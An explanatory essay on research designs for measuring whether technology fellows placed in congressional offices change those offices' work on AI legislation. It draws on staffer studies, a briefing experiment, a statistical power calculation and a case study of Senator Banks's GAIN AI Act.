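For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) interviewed ten TechCongress fellows and seven of their supervisors. Shorr traced seven of ten decisions to host a fellow to the member's committee assignments. A member who joins a committee that handles technology will take up technology bills with or without a fellow. Senator Blumenthal's office, one of the Horizon hosts that Politico listed in 2023, had a TechCongress fellow in 2018, so it had been interested in technology for at least five years when he proposed licensing AI.

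Fellows also choose their offices, and a fellow with several offers who wants to work on AI legislation will probably pick an office that is about to write some. Selection can also work in the other direction, if an office asks for a fellow because it has fallen behind. That office might do less on AI than others even if the fellow helped a great deal.

### Before and after, beside similar offices

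A better comparison follows the same offices over time. The researcher measures how much each host office's work on AI changed from the year before the fellow arrived to the year of the fellowship, then subtracts the change over the same period in similar offices without a fellow. Suppose the share of host offices that sponsored an AI bill rose from 20 to 40 percent, while the share of similar offices rose from 20 to 35 percent. The researcher would attribute 15 points of the host offices' increase to Congress's growing interest in AI and the other 5 to the fellows.

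This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without any fellows. The researcher can check whether they changed by similar amounts in earlier years. But an office often takes a fellow just as something else changes. If a senator joins the Commerce Committee in January and hosts a fellow in February, the earlier trends will still match, but the estimated effect of the fellow will include the effect of the new seat. The comparison group should therefore include members who recently joined the same committees.

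It should also match the hosts on how long their members are likely to stay. Fong, Lowande and Rauh studied which congressional aides attended training in overseeing the executive branch, run by three nonprofits including POGO, in *Expertise acquisition in Congress*. Offices whose member would stay for the next Congress sent 36 percent more aides than offices whose member was in a final term. Aides and offices seem to seek expertise when they expect to use it, so an office that is about to close is a poor comparison for a host whose senator has four years left.

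Most staffing changes leave no unaffected offices to compare with the affected ones. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* explains that cuts in congressional resources are rare and usually hit a whole chamber at once. One exception was in 1995, when the House abolished its legislative service organizations, groups of members that had their own staff. The leaders of those groups lost staff whom other members had never had. Fellowships are more promising for research than most staffing changes because every year some offices get a fellow and most do not.

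### The offices that fellows turned down

Matching also leaves some offices that wanted a fellow without one. When a fellow turns down one office and joins another, both offices wanted the same help from the same person at the same time. Comparing the two offices over the following year removes much of the selection bias on the offices' side.

*Getting Your Foot in the Door*, by Sciepura, Wall and Linos, uses a similar comparison to study careers. It follows 2,141 applicants to four American public service fellowships, none specializing in AI, and compares fellows with finalists who did not take part. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap then shrank but lasted up to eight years. Finalists more often went to universities, consulting or law firms, and other private employers, according to a summary by The People Lab,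 the Harvard research group that ran the study, titled *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories*.

That is good evidence that fellowships bring people into government who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, but it does not show what they changed once they arrived. To find out, a program would have to record every offer its fellows received and share the records with a researcher, who could then compare the bills, letters and hearing questions of the offices that got a fellow with those of the offices that were turned down. The Horizon Institute for Public Service reports that it has placed all of its fellows, so it has no unplaced fellows to study. But most fellows receive several offers, so many offices must have been turned down.

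Fellows may prefer the senator with the better chance of passing a bill, in which case the offices they chose would have done more even without them. A coin toss would solve this if fellows who liked two offices equally agreed to it. Some of the offices they turned down would also find another fellow, perhaps from AAAS, and the study would then be comparing two offices that both had fellows.

### Following aides from one office to the next

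Ordinary aides change offices, which gives researchers another way to separate an aide's effect from the office's. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, used employment records to study the Congresses from 1997 to 2010. They tied two members together if the same aide had worked for both in the current Congress or the previous two. They then asked whether tied members were more alike than their party, seniority and other traits would predict:

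yᵢ = ρ × (average y of the members tied to i) + other factors + error

In the first version, y is a score for how many bills a member introduces, how important those bills are and how far they get. When only senior aides such as chiefs of staff counted as ties, ρ was 0.043. If the tied members' scores rose by one point, which is about the average member's score, the model would predict a rise of 0.043 points for the member tied to them. Adding policy aides reduced the estimate to 0.013, too small to distinguish from zero.

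For voting records, the pattern was reversed. Senior aides alone made no measurable difference, while senior and policy aides together gave a small ρ of 0.028. The voting result is more relevant to fellows, since most of them do the work of policy aides.

Members may hire aides from colleagues who resemble them. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at pairs of offices that had not yet shared a senior aide but would do so in one of the next two Congresses. An aide who has not moved cannot have carried anything from one office to the other. For these future ties, ρ for legislative effectiveness was 0.027. This is not reliably above zero, but its margin of error includes the 0.043 found for real ties. In the Congress of 2003–2004, ρ was 0.215 for future ties and 0.193 for real ties, the largest estimate for real ties in any Congress. Hiring from similar colleagues could therefore account for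 the whole result in that Congress, which Montgomery and Nyhan used to illustrate the size of the effect. In the state houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, members who shared aides did not consistently vote more alike.

Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns*, made closer use of the moves themselves. If office B starts producing more bills when an aide arrives from office A, and A produces fewer, their model credits the aide:

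bills from an office in a quarter = sum of its aides' effects + effect of the office + effect of the quarter + error

They applied this to about 2,800 House aides who changed offices between 2016 and 2022, and counted the bills each member backed from the day of introduction. Aides accounted for about 40 percent of the gap between the more and less productive halves of the House (37 to 49 percent, depending on the method). The share was only 20 to 25 percent for bills that got out of committee or passed the House, stages where committee staff and party leaders matter more.

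Aides added about 1.4 bills a quarter on average, but the median aide added almost none, and a handful added as many as a representative does. If fellows vary as much, the average for a small group will depend mostly on whether it happens to include an exceptional one.

An aide's effect also appeared in the quarter they arrived and disappeared in the quarter they left. If a fellow's effect followed the same pattern, it would last a year, or longer if the office hired them. This finding is in tension with Montgomery and Nyhan's argument, which assumes that aides have a lasting effect on the offices they have left. The offices might still stay alike because their staffs keep talking to each other.

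Researchers could not easily apply Kao and Ji's method to fellows, because House payroll records omit outside-funded fellows and most fellows work in only one host office. The method could cover former fellows who later took paid jobs with two or more members, but there are few of them. An aide's estimated effect also includes the influence of outsiders who keep working with the aide. Kao and Ji point out that lobbyists may follow an aide from office to office with ideas or finished bills. If a fellow brought in a draft from a think tank that shares the fellowship's donor, the model would attribute the draft's effect to the fellow, and the estimate would not show where the draft came from.

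### What a 15-minute briefing can do

Part of a fellow's job is to explain technical bills to busy people, and the political scientist Adam Zelizer has tested experimentally whether such explanations have an effect. He worked as an unpaid intern, a role rather like a fellow's, for a veterans' caucus in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators. Each was briefed on about four of the bills, chosen at random, with a one-page report and about 15 minutes of discussion. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Zelizer said that it took about 20 briefings to gain one cosponsor. Because the bills were assigned at random, the legislators' existing interests cannot explain the added cosponsors.

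Legislators in that building shared outer offices, where their assistants sat together and talked all day. After a second round of briefings the next year, Zelizer estimated that briefing one legislator also made that legislator's office mate more likely to cosponsor the bill. This spillover was about 60 percent as large as the direct effect.

The bills were obscure and fairly popular. One would have stopped a scholarship from running out early for students training as military officers. Legislators usually have firmer views on controversial bills, so a briefing on chip exports would probably change fewer minds. A bill can also gain support and still not become law, as happened with the scholarship bill, which failed because it cost money.

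Members of Congress also rely on colleagues' expertise. In *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, Fong studied members who joined a committee mid-session to replace one who had died, resigned or transferred. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new member's bills then voted with that member about four more times a session on the committee's subjects. Fong estimated that following better-informed colleagues, known as cue-taking, accounts for between 5.4 and 31.5 percent of all voting decisions.

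These findings make a fellow's influence more plausible but harder to measure. A fellow who improves one senator's grasp of AI may also change the votes of the senator's allies, whom a researcher would choose for comparison. Suppose a fellow raises the host's chance of backing a bill by 10 points and, through conversation, raises the allies' chance by 6. Comparing the host with the allies would then show an effect of only 4 points. Spillovers can also stop bills from being introduced. One fellow told Shorr about calling other offices to talk them out of technology proposals that seemed misguided, sometimes successfully. In a count of bills, those successes would appear as inactivity in offices that had no fellow.

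### Fifteen host offices

TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announced 15 placements for 2026, which is about as many congressional hosts as one program supplies in a year. Suppose that 20 percent of offices sponsor an AI bill in a typical year, and that a researcher compares 15 host offices with 60 similar ones. The standard error, which shows how far chance alone would typically move the difference between the two groups, is:

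√(0.2 × 0.8 / 15 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 60) ≈ 0.115, or 11.5 percentage points

By the usual standards, a study should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level. Here, the effect would have to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly 32 percentage points. That means about eight of the 15 host offices would have to sponsor an AI bill, compared with three if they had no fellows.

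| Host offices | Comparison offices | Standard error (points) | Smallest effect found reliably (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 11.5 | 32 |
| 15 | 520 | 10.5 | 29 |
| 60 | 240 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 150 | 385 | 3.9 | 11 |

Adding comparison offices barely reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the small number of hosts. The second and fourth rows already use all 535 voting members of Congress. Even with 150 hosts, the study would probably miss an effect of about 5 points, the size of the effect of Zelizer's briefings.

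In a small study with 15 host offices and 60 comparison offices, a positive estimate has to reach about 23 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 5 points, any significant positive estimate will exaggerate it more than fourfold. Finding no significant effect would also be weak evidence that fellows are harmless or useless, because the study would probably miss an effect of that size.

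Zelizer could detect a small effect with 75 legislators because he assigned the briefings bill by bill, giving him 1,200 legislator-bill pairs. A fellow is placed in an office for all its bills at once, so counting more bills per office adds much less information.

Bills are also a poor measure of what fellows do. Of the ten fellows Shorr interviewed, seven had used letters to agencies or companies, six had worked on hearings, and only two had worked on bills. A researcher who counted letters and hearing questions would have more to compare. Pooling several programs over several years would help more, though an AI fellowship in 2019 may have had little in common with one in 2026.

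### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

With so few cases, a researcher may learn more from tracing one bill closely than from a statistical study. The researcher picks a clause, finds the earliest draft that contains it, and uses emails and interviews to learn who proposed the clause and who else wanted it. The researcher must then judge whether someone else would have added the clause anyway, which is the hardest step.

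Senator Banks's GAIN AI Act of 2025 is a good candidate for this test because he had hosted a Horizon fellow. The bill would have given American customers a right of first refusal when a chipmaker applied for a license to export advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders*, 2025).

Banks's office and Senator Warren's wrote their joint letters about Nvidia during the fellowship, before the bill was drafted. The Washington Examiner did not report whether the fellow was still in Banks's office by then. The office's silence about the fellow's role means little, because congressional offices ignore many questions from reporters.

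Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that by late September 2025, Senator Roger Wicker had included the bill's text in his package of amendments to the annual defense bill, and David Sacks was urging Republican senators to drop it. The Senate passed the defense bill with the text included by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). In November the White House's legislative affairs office joined Sacks's effort, and Axios put the measure's chances at "slim to none".

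Lawmakers left the chip export bill out of the final defense act in December. The act still had a whole title on AI and other new technologies, as Kraus (2026) describes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, so they were not avoiding the subject. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credited Nvidia. That may be right, but testing Nvidia's influence requires a counterfactual, just as testing a fellow's does. The White House might have blocked the bill without any lobbying.

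Although Congress rejected the GAIN AI Act, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says that the bill's core principles went into the administration's January 2026 rule on the H200, an Nvidia chip. By July 2026 Banks was promoting a successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write that rule into law. If his account is correct, anyone who shaped the GAIN AI Act may have had some effect on policy. But Banks, as the bill's sponsor, has reason to claim credit, and the administration could have arrived at the same principles without the bill.

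Several people and groups other than the fellow could have been behind the bill. Banks may have wanted it himself. In October he told a reporter that recent changes to the text had "made it stronger in a lot of ways", according to Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025). The remark shows that he followed the drafting, but not who first suggested the idea. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) lists Microsoft and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, among the supporters. Microsoft had a commercial reason to want the bill, because it buys enormous numbers of AI chips and would have been among the first customers served. A few records would help a lot in choosing between these explanations.

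| Record | What it could show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate forms 41.6 and 41.4 | Whether the fellow was still in the office during the drafting | Senate Office of Public Records |
| Dated drafts and instructions to the Senate's legislative drafters | When each clause appeared and who asked for it | Banks's office |
| Memos and emails from companies and advocacy groups | Whether an outsider supplied the idea or the wording first | Banks's office and the senders |
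| Letters and emails between Banks's office and the Commerce Department | Whether officials used the bill in writing the H200 rule | Both; the department's copies may be open to a Freedom of Information Act request |
| Interviews with senior aides to Banks and Warren | Whether either senator wanted such a bill before the fellow arrived | The aides |

The forms are the first thing to check, because a fellow who left before the drafting began could have had only an indirect part in it. If a memo proposing the right of first refusal predates the fellow's arrival, the fellow did not originate the proposal. If the fellow wrote the first such memo and no outside group had already circulated the idea, that would be strong evidence of influence.

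The most likely finding is in between, that a fellow researched or drafted what senior aides had already decided to do. One manager told Shorr that a fellow "just made us so much faster". A fellow in Banks's office may have sped up the work in the same way, but the senator would still be responsible for the bill's purpose. Tracing the fellow's influence back to Horizon's donors would take separate evidence, such as an email in which a group they fund gave the fellow the idea. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so Banks would have to release most of these records voluntarily.

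### What fellowship programs measure

Fellowship programs are well placed to collect such evidence, but they mostly publish figures about careers, which also partly reflect whom the programs select. For example, according to a Horizon call posted by Binghamton University, over 90 percent of alumni work in policy and government jobs. If 60 percent of the finalists Horizon rejected also ended up in such jobs, the program's effect would be about 30 percentage points.

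Outside evaluations have relied on interviews. Founders Pledge spoke to several current and former Horizon fellows, all of whom said the program had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge judged it too early to be confident about the program's effect on careers, and did not examine whether host offices had acted differently.

TechCongress has a better reason to count jobs, because it aims to persuade Congress to hire its own technologists. Shorr's evaluation treats a host's decision to keep a fellow as the clearest sign of success. The Ford Foundation funded the evaluation, according to FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress*. Shorr wrote that the project did not focus on judging performance or looking for weaknesses, and interviewed only fellows and their supervisors, who had chosen each other. The evaluation is still one of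 the most detailed accounts of technology fellows' daily work. One fellow attributed success on Capitol Hill to being "an activist more than a technologist". The fellow was talking about the skill of breaking problems into manageable pieces, though critics of outside-funded fellows might cite the remark.

TechCongress' *Our impact* credits fellows with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which banned imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang. That implies the law would have failed or come later without them, but the bill had overwhelming support in both parties. *Our impact* also says, more modestly, that fellows helped organize the Senate hearing at which Sam Altman urged Congress to license advanced AI. This is weak grounds for mapping a tie between TechCongress and the licensing proposal, because Altman was by then the best-known executive in AI, and a subcommittee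 planning a hearing on AI would hardly have needed a fellow to suggest him.
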